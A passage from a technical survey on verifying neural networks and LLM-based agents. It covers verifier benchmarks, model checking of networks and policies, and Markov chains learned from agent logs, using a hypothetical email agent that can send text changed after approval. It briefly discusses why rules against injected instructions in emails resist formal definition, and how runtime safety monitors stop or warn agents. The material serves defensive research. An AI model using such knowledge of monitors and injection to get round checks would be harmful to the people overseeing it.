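| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
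| Photo classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Aircraft taxiing, partly transformer | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, one-bit networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |

The number of possible cases is a poor guide to how long a good tool takes. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each, so a verifier could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools have since solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

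The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has more parameters than GPT-2, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 problems. Each problem is to determine whether small changes to a photo, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them, can change the predicted class. Such changes probably leave most units always on or always off.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. They process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They were deliberately kept small, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and one standard component was replaced with a simpler one. The property to check is that the predicted class stays the same whenever each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. α,β-CROWN settled 123 of the 200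 problems within 100 seconds each.

Attention is one reason for the difficulty. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so fixing some units as on or off no longer turns the network into a linear formula. The selection of problems also affects the solved share. The proposers removed images for which a simple method could already find a proof or an attack succeeded, so the share describes problems of intermediate difficulty and isn't directly comparable with the result for VGGNet16.

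Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but its ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason for caution. The vision-transformer benchmark's proposers also warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because it contains hardly any problems with a known violation. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

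The taxiing and image-generation benchmarks show that verification tools can handle larger networks with transformer parts if the input is only four or five numbers. An agent's input is a long text, and its network is large.

No tool proved any of the 45 problems safe for the one-bit networks that recognize traffic signs. This is weak evidence about the tools' ability to prove safety, because α,β-CROWN found real violations in 36 of the problems, so at most nine could have been safe.

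These limits may change quickly. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a first attempt on a complete language model, checks whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that encode its input shift slightly. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. A less cautious setting certified 54 percent, but testing showed that it could produce wrong certificates. The researchers chose the safer setting because it removed the errors they had seen, so its certificates are strong evidence rather than strict proof. A region this small presumably contains no text other than the original, so even a valid certificate would not show what the model does when someone rewords an email.

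### Networks inside a model checker

The competition tools check one run of a network from input to output. Some researchers have instead translated whole networks into models for the kind of checker described earlier.

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) gave the checker nuXmv a network with 20 hidden units that uses five gene measurements to distinguish two types of leukaemia. At each step, the checker chooses an error for each measurement and tests whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers started with large errors and reduced them until no counterexample remained. With errors of up to 11 percent, the diagnosis stayed correct for every test patient whom the network had originally diagnosed correctly.

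This result covers only errors in whole percentages. Each measurement can therefore have 23 possible errors, from −11% to +11%, and five measurements give 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, combinations for each patient. Each additional measurement would multiply that number by 23. nuXmv can represent such sets as formulas without listing every combination, but Naseer and colleagues still describe the growth as exponential.

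Sena and colleagues treat the network as an ordinary program. They write its sums and activation functions as source code, with the permitted inputs as an assumption at the start and the rule to be checked as an assertion at the end. They replace complicated activation functions with lookup tables. The software model checker ESBMC then looks for an input that makes the assertion fail, using the same rounding as the real program. In 52 test cases on flower and image classifiers, the method handled networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. It is slower than the best competition tools on networks of similar size, but it checks the program that will run.

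Networks with memory are harder to check. In a *spiking* network, each neuron adds up incoming pulses over time and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) translates such networks into models for the probabilistic checker PRISM. In the most detailed version of these models, a single neuron has 18 reachable states, a chain of two has 246, a chain of three 13,180 and a chain of four 362,289. Five neurons arranged in a diamond used up the 2 gigabytes of memory available.

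These spiking neurons behave randomly and must recover after each pulse, so they have more states than a ReLU unit, which stores nothing between runs. But a language model also carries information from step to step, in its text. The spiking networks show how quickly the number of states grows when a checker has to track such memory exactly.

### Why a smaller model of the network needs facts about it

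The obvious remedy is abstraction. Zandian Jazi and colleagues round the connection strengths between neurons from a scale of −100 to 100 to whole numbers from −3 to 3, which reduces the diamond of five neurons to 98 states.

The rounding makes the smaller model lose real steps and add false ones. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 80 receives a pulse of strength 80, which should make it fire. After rounding, the pulse has strength 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent. Now suppose a neuron with a threshold of 120 receives two pulses of strength 50. They add up to 100, so it should stay silent. After rounding, each pulse has strength 2 and the threshold is 4, so the neuron fires. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that, in a single step, such errors occur only near the threshold, and that avoiding them completely would require rounding so fine that it would save nothing.

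An engineer could instead start from havoc semantics, which keeps every real step, and use abstraction refinement to add detail about the network only when a counterexample requires it. The faulty email agent's tool layer allows the path *write, approve, write, send*. To remove that path, the engineer needs to know that the network never requests a send if the text has changed since it was last approved.

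That claim covers every history with an outdated approval, including every possible draft, user request and incoming email. Despite the abstraction, proving it would still require verifying a language model over a vast set of inputs, and current tools struggle even with tiny transformers and invisible changes to an image.

The set of histories with an outdated approval also has an awkward shape for most verifiers, which start from a box (a range for each input number). The histories differ in length and wording, so they do not form a box around any one example. A box large enough to hold them all would leave most units undecided, and the calculated ranges would be too wide to prove anything.

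Running the network on a single history gives much less information than a proof. If the network requests a send, the violation is real. If it doesn't, the engineer can rule out only that history, and ruling out 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ histories one at a time is not feasible. If the engineer tests a thousand histories and then removes the send step for every history, the checker may miss a real violation. Testing every case does work for small networks in a known environment with few states, because the checker can run the network once in each state.

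Refinement can also happen inside the network. For example, in the two-unit network above, the ranges were the abstraction, and splitting on the undecided unit restored the missing detail. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies refinement to transformers. But each split can double the remaining work, so too many splits lead back to the original number of cases.

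### Rules without a formal definition

Even an unlimited verifier would need an exact rule to check. In neural network verification, the rule usually has the form "if the input lies in set H, the output must lie in set G". Some rules about text fit this form, such as Sälzer and colleagues' example that a network may accept a text only if every key from one list is followed immediately by a value from another. A short program can test whether any text meets this condition, or whether the recipient in a send call is on an approved list.

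The rule "Ignore instructions injected into incoming emails" does not fit. H would have to contain every text with an injected instruction, and G every response that does not follow it. Suppose a colleague emails the user, "Please forward the draft to Anna." If the user has told the agent to handle this colleague's requests, forwarding the draft is correct. If the user only asked for a summary, forwarding it is the failure that the rule should prevent. Whether the agent should forward the draft depends on what the user wanted, which the user may have expressed vaguely or not at all.

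A list of forbidden phrases would be exact, but an attacker could reword the injected instruction or write it in another language. Another exact rule would require the agent to make the same tool calls whatever the incoming email contains. That would stop injected instructions from changing the calls, but it would also stop the agent from booking a meeting time that a customer proposes. A second language model could judge whether a response follows an injected instruction, but then the rule would contain a neural network too, and a proof would have to cover both networks.

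The safeNLP benchmark replaces a rule about meaning with a rule about numbers. One of its two small classifiers recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers changed the characters, words or whole phrasing of every relevant sentence, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The rule requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

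This rule is exact, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding violations in the other 662. But a violating point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

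## Checking small neural policies inside a known environment

It is infeasible to prove something about a language model for every possible text, but running the model on one text takes seconds. If an agent's environment has a few thousand states, and each state leads to one fixed prompt, an engineer can run the network in every state and record its action. The recorded actions then replace the open choice of action in the environment model. As long as the environment model is accurate, every path the checker returns is one that this network would follow.

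### Querying the network state by state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, introduced a tool that works this way. The engineer describes the environment as a *Markov decision process*, a transition system in which each action leads to its possible next states with fixed probabilities. The policy has three parts. An encoder I turns a state s into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and a parser O extracts the name of an action from the answer:

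π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The tool builds the model in a loop:

1. Take a state that it has not examined yet, beginning with the initial one.
2. Encode the state as a prompt that explains the task, gives the current values and asks for the name of one action.
3. Query the language model and parse its answer.
4. Add the successors of that action, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
5. Repeat until no unexamined state is left.

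The result is a *Markov chain*, since it has probabilities but no open choices. The tool passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as easy to integrate into other software. Storm computes the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state. A safety rule holds exactly when this probability is zero.

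Checking the faulty email agent would take at most four queries to its network, because the run ends in S4 and S5. The network can only write in S0, has two options in S1, and has three each in S2 and S3, so there are 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible policies. Only one breaks the rule, by approving in S1, writing in S2 and sending in S3. Three others send an approved email. The remaining 14 never send anything. For example, a policy that writes in S1 stays there and rewrites the draft forever. Most policies that pass the safety check therefore never finish the task, so the engineer should also compute the probability that the agent does.

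### Results for five language models

Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models on three tasks. In Taxi, the model drives a car on a grid and must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes, and only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. In Stock Market, it buys, sells or holds shares and must not go bankrupt. For comparison, the researchers also checked small networks trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table gives the probability of the bad event.

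| Policy | Taxi: no fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral never reaches the goal on Frozen Lake, because its chain has only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. A policy that always answers "up" would produce the same four states and ten transitions by sliding back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes. Mistral seems to beat the trained network only because the network tries to cross and falls in 18 percent of the time. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822, so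 the trained network does about as well as possible. The zeros for Stock Market may be equally uninformative, since a trader who always holds can't go bankrupt either.

The results also depend on the prompts. The Taxi prompt gave the position, the fuel level and the location of the gas station, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find a better prompt. The probabilities therefore describe a language model together with its encoder and parser. They are weak evidence about larger models, or even about these five with other prompts.

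### What the method requires

The tool does not inspect the network's weights, so the network's size and architecture affect only how long each output takes to compute. The hardness results for network verification also do not apply, because the tool runs the network on one input at a time. But it depends on three conditions.

The first requirement is a complete model of the environment. If the real approval tool sometimes hangs and the model leaves this out, the check does not cover what the network does after a hang. Gross gives an example of six taxi policies that all delivered both passengers with probability 1 in a task that ended after two passengers. When Gross extended the task to three passengers, two of the six never completed the third job. They made their mistakes in states that come after the original model ends. Similarly, an email agent that passes a check ending at the first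 sent email could fail on the second.

The answers must also be reproducible. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. The result then holds for that seed, that prompt and that version of the network. In the terms of the LLMbda calculus, it covers one answer book. Reproducibility is difficult with hosted models. Gross notes that their answers can vary even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token.

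*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. This requires the probability of each action, which the software that ran the five language models did not provide. Even with these probabilities, a safety check that allows no violations would gain little, because a language model gives every token a nonzero probability before any cutoff. The checker would therefore have to follow every action, as it does with havoc semantics. The probabilities help only if the rule allows a small risk, such as one violation in a million runs.

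Finally, the policy must be *memoryless*, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. The email agent would have to do the same thing whenever the same flags are set, whatever it has read. If the tool layer refuses a call and the state stays the same, a memoryless network gets the same prompt and repeats the call forever. Gross's taxi and trading policies avoid this because the software replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. A deployed agent would need the same fallback for the results of the check to apply to it.

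### The cost of including history

The queries take most of the time. On Stock Market, Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states, or about one second per state. At that speed, a million reachable states would take 11.6 days. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or 15 minutes per state. A million states would take 28 years at that rate.

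A tool layer modeled only with flags rarely has a million states. The number grows quickly once the network's choice also depends on earlier events, because the engineer then has to add those events to the state. If the results of the last 12 tool calls matter, and each call has 10 possible results, there are 10¹² histories. The network's own choices add none, because it always gives the same answer to the same history. Querying the network on every history would take about 31,700 years at one second per query, or 32 years with a thousand queries running at a time.

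Shorter histories are manageable. Four steps give 10,000 histories, which take less than three hours, and six steps give a million, which take 11.6 days. But ten possible results per call is a low estimate for a tool that returns text, such as an email search.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that most existing methods share this limitation, treating a policy as memoryless and examining one decision at a time. It discusses recurrent networks, which store their memory as a list of numbers. A verifier would need to determine which of these lists a real history can produce. The usual approximations also include lists that no history produces, which causes false alarms. Transformers read a history of variable length directly, and the survey calls verifying them an open problem.

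### Small networks written by a language model

An engineer can reduce the computation per query by using a small network as the policy. In Gross's 2026 experiments, two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, read the environment model and wrote the network's weights as plain numbers. The largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The weights are fixed once written, so the check is reproducible even if the language model's output is not.

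Both models did this well. On Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a taxi task with 8,560 states, the first version of the network reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs.

One further run shows why the check is still necessary. The taxi had to deliver two passengers and never carry a passenger when it had less than four units of fuel. DeepSeek's first network chose a best action in only 37.9 percent of the states, but met the requirement with probability 1. After DeepSeek corrected the network using a list of its wrong choices, the new version chose a best action in 98.4 percent of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. Wrong actions matter only in states that the taxi enters, and a single one on the route it always takes is enough to violate the requirement. Storm found the failure, and one more correction fixed it.

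### Merging states with predicates

If a small network's environment has too many states to visit one by one, the engineer can merge them. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, do this with *predicates*, which are conditions such as x ≤ 3. States that agree on every predicate become one merged state. The method, called policy predicate abstraction, includes a step from merged state A to merged state B by action a only if a solver can find a real state in A where

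- the environment allows a,
- a leads to a state in B, and
- the network picks a.

If no such state exists, the network can't take that step anywhere in A, and the checker leaves it out. The model keeps every step the network can take, so a search that finds no violation still proves the policy safe. Each question involves one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network. A bounded search that includes the network needs a copy for every step of the path, which soon makes the formula too large.

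The solver queries are still hard because the network takes whole numbers as inputs, while solvers for neural networks work with real numbers. Vinzent and Hoffmann describe a workaround in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. The solver first searches for any real-valued solution. If there is none, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns a fractional value, such as x = 2.5, the tool runs the solver again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

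If there are too few predicates, each merged state covers so many inputs that these questions take very long to answer, but the number of merged states grows extremely fast as predicates are added. The tool looks for the best number in between by abstraction refinement, starting with no predicates and adding some after each false alarm.

### False alarms caused by the policy

Including the policy in the model can produce a new kind of spurious counterexample. Suppose a small network controls the email agent, and a colleague may edit the draft once after each approval, changing up to 20 words. The model stores the number of changed words, c, as a value from 0 to 50. The tool layer keeps the old approval, as before. The network requests a new approval if c is between 1 and 39, but it has learned to send the email if c is 40 or more.

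The first abstraction only distinguishes c = 0 from c > 0. The solver searches for a state with an old approval and c > 0 in which the network sends, and finds one with c = 40. The checker therefore returns the path *write, approve, colleague's edit, send*. When the tool replays this path, the edit might change only 12 words, in which case the network requests a new approval instead of sending.

Under havoc semantics, this path would be a real violation, but here it is spurious because the check covers only what this network does. The refinement compares the state that the replay reached (c = 12) with the one that the solver found (c = 40) and adds the predicate c < 40 to separate them. Vinzent and colleagues call this *witness splitting*. In the next round, the edit leads only to states with c < 40, and the solver finds no such state in which the network sends a changed text. This proves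 the rule for this network, although the flaw in the tool layer remains.

### Network sizes and success rates

The 2023 experiments used planning puzzles: stacking blocks, sliding numbered tiles and delivering packages by truck. Each network had two hidden layers. Each of the 27 cases had a 12-hour time limit.

| Units per hidden layer | Proved safe | Violation found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
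| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Among networks with 64 units per layer, the tool took 82 seconds to check one that stacks four blocks and almost 12 hours to check one that solves a tile puzzle. All the violations were at most four steps long.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, the checker from the leukaemia example. Its algorithms found all six violations, three of them faster than the new tool, but did not prove any network safe. General checkers can be good enough to find a bad path even when they cannot prove a network safe.

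*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to probabilistic environments. The extended method computes lower and upper bounds on the highest probability with which a policy can reach an unsafe state, for instance 0.37 and 0.41. The networks were the same sizes as before, and the tool finished 16 of 32 cases. In ten of these 16, the probability was at least 0.95, so most of the completed checks confirmed that a policy was unsafe.

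The researchers also gave the problems to five general probabilistic checkers, with the networks written in the checkers' own languages. Storm solved one problem, and the other four checkers solved none. This is consistent with Gross's results with Storm, because there the network ran outside the checker and Storm received only a finished chain with at most a few thousand states. The planning puzzles have too many states for that approach. Visiting every state is simpler when there are few, which is why Vinzent and colleagues dropped a car-racing benchmark from their 2023 tests.

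Policy predicate abstraction can't handle a language model because the solver has to reason about the network's units. The largest networks in these experiments had 128 hidden units, a tiny fraction of the number in GPT-2.

### Searching for violations when a proof fails

If neither method finishes, the engineer can still search for violations. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) estimated a small graph of the policy's behaviour from recorded runs and checked it with Storm. They then looked for violations that were not in the graph by running the policy from states with a high estimated risk, a step called *falsification*. If a state was too similar to the recorded ones, the program altered it to make it less familiar.

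The tasks were two navigation problems, Maze and Navigation2, and a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. Falsification found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. For insulin dosing, a rival method that ignored state familiarity found the most violations, 100, but these violations were closer to the recorded data.

In this setting, Storm finding no violations was weak evidence of safety, because the graph it checked contained only what the recordings covered. Le and colleagues showed this by adding a safeguard that hands control to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, while falsification still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

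Violations also remain unconfirmed until someone reproduces them from a normal starting state. Le and colleagues treat a violation found in the graph as certain, but the graph merges similar states and can join parts of different runs into a path that never occurs. In the insulin task, the action stored for a merged state matched the policy's own action in only 37 percent of cases. Falsification, as they describe it, counts a violation when a learned estimate of risk passes a threshold, and the altered states may be impossible to reach.

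*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unreachable states by starting each run in a permitted initial state and letting the policy choose every action. The testing program controls only the environment. When an action has several possible outcomes, the program favors the one that seems closest to an unsafe state. This is a form of *fuzzing*, or testing with many automatically generated inputs. Wherever outcomes varied and the fuzzer found any unsafe runs, this method found many more than picking outcomes at random. In the block-stacking tasks, no version of the fuzzer found an unsafe run in 1,000 attempts per policy, but one may still exist.

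To find which decision was to blame, Jain and colleagues then define a *fault* as a decision that leads from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none could. Their best algorithm found at least one fault in 86 percent of the unsafe runs, and usually exactly one. In the path *write, approve, write, send*, the fault is the last decision, to send. The second write was not a fault, because the agent could still have requested a new approval afterward. The engineer now knows which of the network's decisions to correct, but may still prefer to repair the write tool.

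### Tool-using agents that qualify

None of these studies tested an agent that uses email or other office tools. For their methods to work on such an agent, the part that picks the next tool must see only a few variables with few possible values, and the model must list every result that a tool can return.

The email agent could meet these conditions if the engineer split it in two. One call to the language model would write the text, without access to tools. Another would receive only the flags and return "write", "approve" or "send". At most four queries would then cover everything the second call can do. The *judge* states in HEXIS come close to this design, since the network picks one label from a fixed set. But the variables it reads may contain free text, which again makes the number of possible prompts practically unlimited.

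The engineer can also deploy the recorded answers as a lookup table in place of the second call. The table gives the same answers as the network did during the check, and it doesn't depend on seeds or on updates to a hosted model. If four flags are enough to choose the next tool, a few lines of ordinary code would work just as well. The method is more useful when there are hundreds or thousands of combinations, too many to write rules for by hand but few enough to query.

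Coding agents and general assistants don't qualify for this kind of check, because their networks read every tool result in full and almost every step creates a state that the check has not covered. They can still be fuzzed, because fuzzing only runs the network. The tester needs simulated tools whose results they can choose, and a measure of how close the agent is to breaking the rule. For the email agent, that measure could be how many of the two conditions, *changed* and *sent*, are still false.

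## Estimating a finite model from recorded agent runs

Most agents see too many different situations for an engineer to query the network in each one, but the company that runs an agent usually has logs of what it did. An engineer can group the logged situations into a few states, count how often the agent moved from one state to another, and turn the counts into probabilities, which gives a Markov chain. Gross and colleagues built their chain by querying the network in every state of a known environment, whereas here the agent's choices come from the logs. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the engineer doesn't have to run or inspect it.

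### From counts to the risk of a bad email

Suppose a log contains 1,000 complete runs of the faulty email agent and records the four flags at every step. The table shows how often the agent took each action in each state and which state followed.

| State | Write | Approve | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0: no text | 1,000 (to S1) | – | – | 1,000 |
| S1: draft | 250 (to S1) | 1,000 (to S2) | – | 1,250 |
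| S2: current text approved | 200 (to S3) | 0 | 990 (to S4) | 1,190 |
| S3: changed since approval | 0 | 190 (to S2) | 10 (to S5) | 200 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. In S2, the agent rewrites the text with probability 200/1,190, or 0.168. In S3, it sends the changed text with probability 0.05 and asks for a new approval with probability 0.95. Let b₂ and b₃ be the probabilities of ever reaching the bad state S5 from S2 and S3. Then

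b₂ = 0.168 × b₃ and b₃ = 0.05 + 0.95 × b₂.

The solution is b₂ = 0.01 and b₃ = 0.06. Every run passes through S2, so the risk from the start is also 1 percent.

The model's overall risk equals the share of logged runs that broke the rule, 10 out of 1,000. The two figures always agree if every run starts in the same state and finishes, and if the engineer uses the raw counts. The model also gives the risk partway through a run, which is six times as high once the agent has changed an approved text. The engineer can also use it to calculate how the risk would change if the agent behaved differently. If the agent rewrote approved texts twice as often but otherwise behaved the same, the risk would rise to 2.5 percent.

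### Choosing the states

The flags work well as states because the tool layer's check and the rule depend on them. For other agents, grouping the recorded situations into states is the hard part.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, take the states from the safety rule. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The rule has three conditions: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of true and false is a state. An engineer also specifies which steps between states are impossible. ProbGuard then estimates the probability of a step from state i to state j as

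(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of logged steps from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of logged steps out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different steps out of i that the engineer considers possible. Adding 1 to each count, called *smoothing*, gives a small probability to possible steps that never occurred. PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each state. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a chosen threshold.

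Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, avoid handwritten conditions by using the agent's last action as the state. They first reduce each logged message to a symbol such as "search" or "edit". Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Put all runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their actions agree.
2. Merge all nodes that the same action leads to.
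3. Delete each transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

In the run *search, edit, search, execute*, for example, the two searches become one state, and the automaton gains a loop from search to edit and back. The automaton has one state for each different action, plus a start state. Automata built from 12 public datasets had between 7 and 43 states. On average, they could replay at least 99.7 percent of a run that was not used to build them.

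*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the conditions from the log. At each tool call, the program records variables such as the number of files written. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, choosing each time the one whose answer best predicts the next tool call. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state.

This criterion can miss distinctions that matter for safety. If the email agent's network chose the next call regardless of whether the text had changed since approval, `changed` would not help predict that call, so the tree would not separate S2 from S3. The model would then lose the distinction that the rule depends on, even though a network that disregards this distinction is dangerous.

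TriCEGAR also leaves the choice of tool open and estimates only where each call leads. Storm then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. The lowest probability of failure is a poor measure of safety because it assumes the agent makes the best choices. For the faulty email agent it would be 0, since the agent can always seek new approval after a change, and the highest probability would be 1. Neither number measures how often the logged network made the mistake.

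### Warnings and failure predictions

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs. When the predicted probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
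|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule cut unsafe runs by 94 percent, but also completed tasks by 82 percent. Stopping runs at random would cut unsafe runs and completed tasks by about the same percentage as each other, so the predictions added only a little at this setting. Warnings worked better, cutting unsafe runs by 65 percent and completed tasks by only 20 percent.

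The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

Cho and colleagues used their automata to predict which runs would fail at their task. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Whether a run fit the automaton predicted failure no better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Adding details for each state, such as error rates, message lengths and how surprising each step was, raised the AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets. On the only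 dataset with safety labels, it was 0.89.

They also built a simple monitor that flags a coding agent when it keeps returning to earlier states. It reached an F1 score of 0.904 after an average of 32 percent of the run. However, 84 percent of this agent's runs fail, so flagging every run as a failure would score 0.914.

In a comparison on five datasets, the automata reached an average AUROC of 0.82, and ProbGuard reached 0.64. The datasets lacked the handwritten safety conditions that ProbGuard is designed to use, so Cho and colleagues substituted the agent's actions.

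The evidence for TriCEGAR is more limited. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary runs from random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or unusual ratios of reads to writes. The program flags runs to which the model assigns a low probability. It detected both kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms when checking for unusual ratios. The researchers attribute these false alarms to states that group too much together.

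### Paths joined from different runs

As in the graph that Le and colleagues built, merging can create violations that no run contained. Suppose the email agent has a fourth action, *search*, which looks something up and changes none of the flags. A log contains 100 runs of each of these kinds:

- *write, approve, search, send*
- *write, search, write, approve, send*

Both are acceptable. However, if the state is just the last action, the searches merge into one state, and a path through the model can start as one kind of run and continue as the other. The model then allows *write, search, send*, which the real tool layer would reject because there is no approval. It also allows *write, approve, search, write, search, send*. The faulty tool layer would execute this path and send changed text under an old approval, even though the agent never did so in the log.

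The model also assigns probabilities to such paths, so with the monitor automaton running alongside, it predicts that 25 percent of runs will break the rule, although none of the 200 logged runs did. Including the monitor's state in the grouping before counting corrects this. A search with a valid approval then always leads to a send, and a search without one always leads to a write, so the predicted risk falls to zero.

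For the traffic rules, ProbGuard adds the monitor only after learning the chain. One rule requires the car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light. In the combined model, a car in a given state is equally likely to stop at the next step whether one second has passed or nine.

A fitted chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends checking this assumption, the chain's fit to the log, and the uncertainty of its estimates before relying on the chain. Cho and colleagues' figures for the coding agent show why the assumption needs testing. Knowing the last action leaves 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing the last two leaves 0.80, so the earlier action removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty.

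Merging can also hide a missing step, such as a skipped approval. Cho and colleagues removed one action from real runs and checked whether the automaton rejected the result. It rejected 98 percent of the altered runs on one coding dataset but only 61 percent on a customer-service dataset.

A violating path from a learned model is therefore only a candidate, and the engineer has to replay it on the tool layer to find out whether it is possible. TriCEGAR's planned refinement, which is not yet in the prototype, would check the path against the log instead. If no logged run supports a step of the counterexample, the program would treat the path as spurious and split a state to remove it. For the email agent, that would discard both the refused path and the real flaw.

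### Steps missing from the log

A log of 1,000 runs, like 1,000 test runs, has a 37 percent chance of missing an event that happens in one run out of 1,000. If the event is missing, a model without smoothing gives it a probability of zero, and a checker reports that a rule forbidding it holds. The automata of Cho and colleagues are even more likely to miss the event, because they drop most transitions that occur only once. The event has another 37 percent chance of occurring exactly once in the log, so the chance that the automaton misses it can be as high as about 74 percent. Dropping these transitions is reasonable for summarizing typical behaviour, but a safety check has to find rare exceptions.

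The number of runs can also be misleading. In the email log, only the 200 visits to S3 show what the agent does with a changed text. If the network sent such a text one time in 100, the chance of never seeing it do so would be 13 percent in 200 visits and 82 percent in 20.

Cho and colleagues derive how many independent runs are enough to observe every transition. If there are r transitions, each appearing in a run with probability at least p, then

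N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

runs are enough, with a chance of at most δ of missing any. For the coding agent's 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. For p = 0.001 it gives about 6,900. The formula ensures only that each transition appears once, whereas the filter usually requires two appearances, so the true number is higher.

Smoothing replaces the zeros with numbers that depend on the amount of data. Suppose the agent visited S3 20 times and always asked for new approval. Three actions are possible there (writing, approving and sending), so ProbGuard's formula puts the probability of sending at 1/23, or 4.3 percent. After 200 such visits it would be 0.5 percent, though the network may be equally likely to send in both cases.

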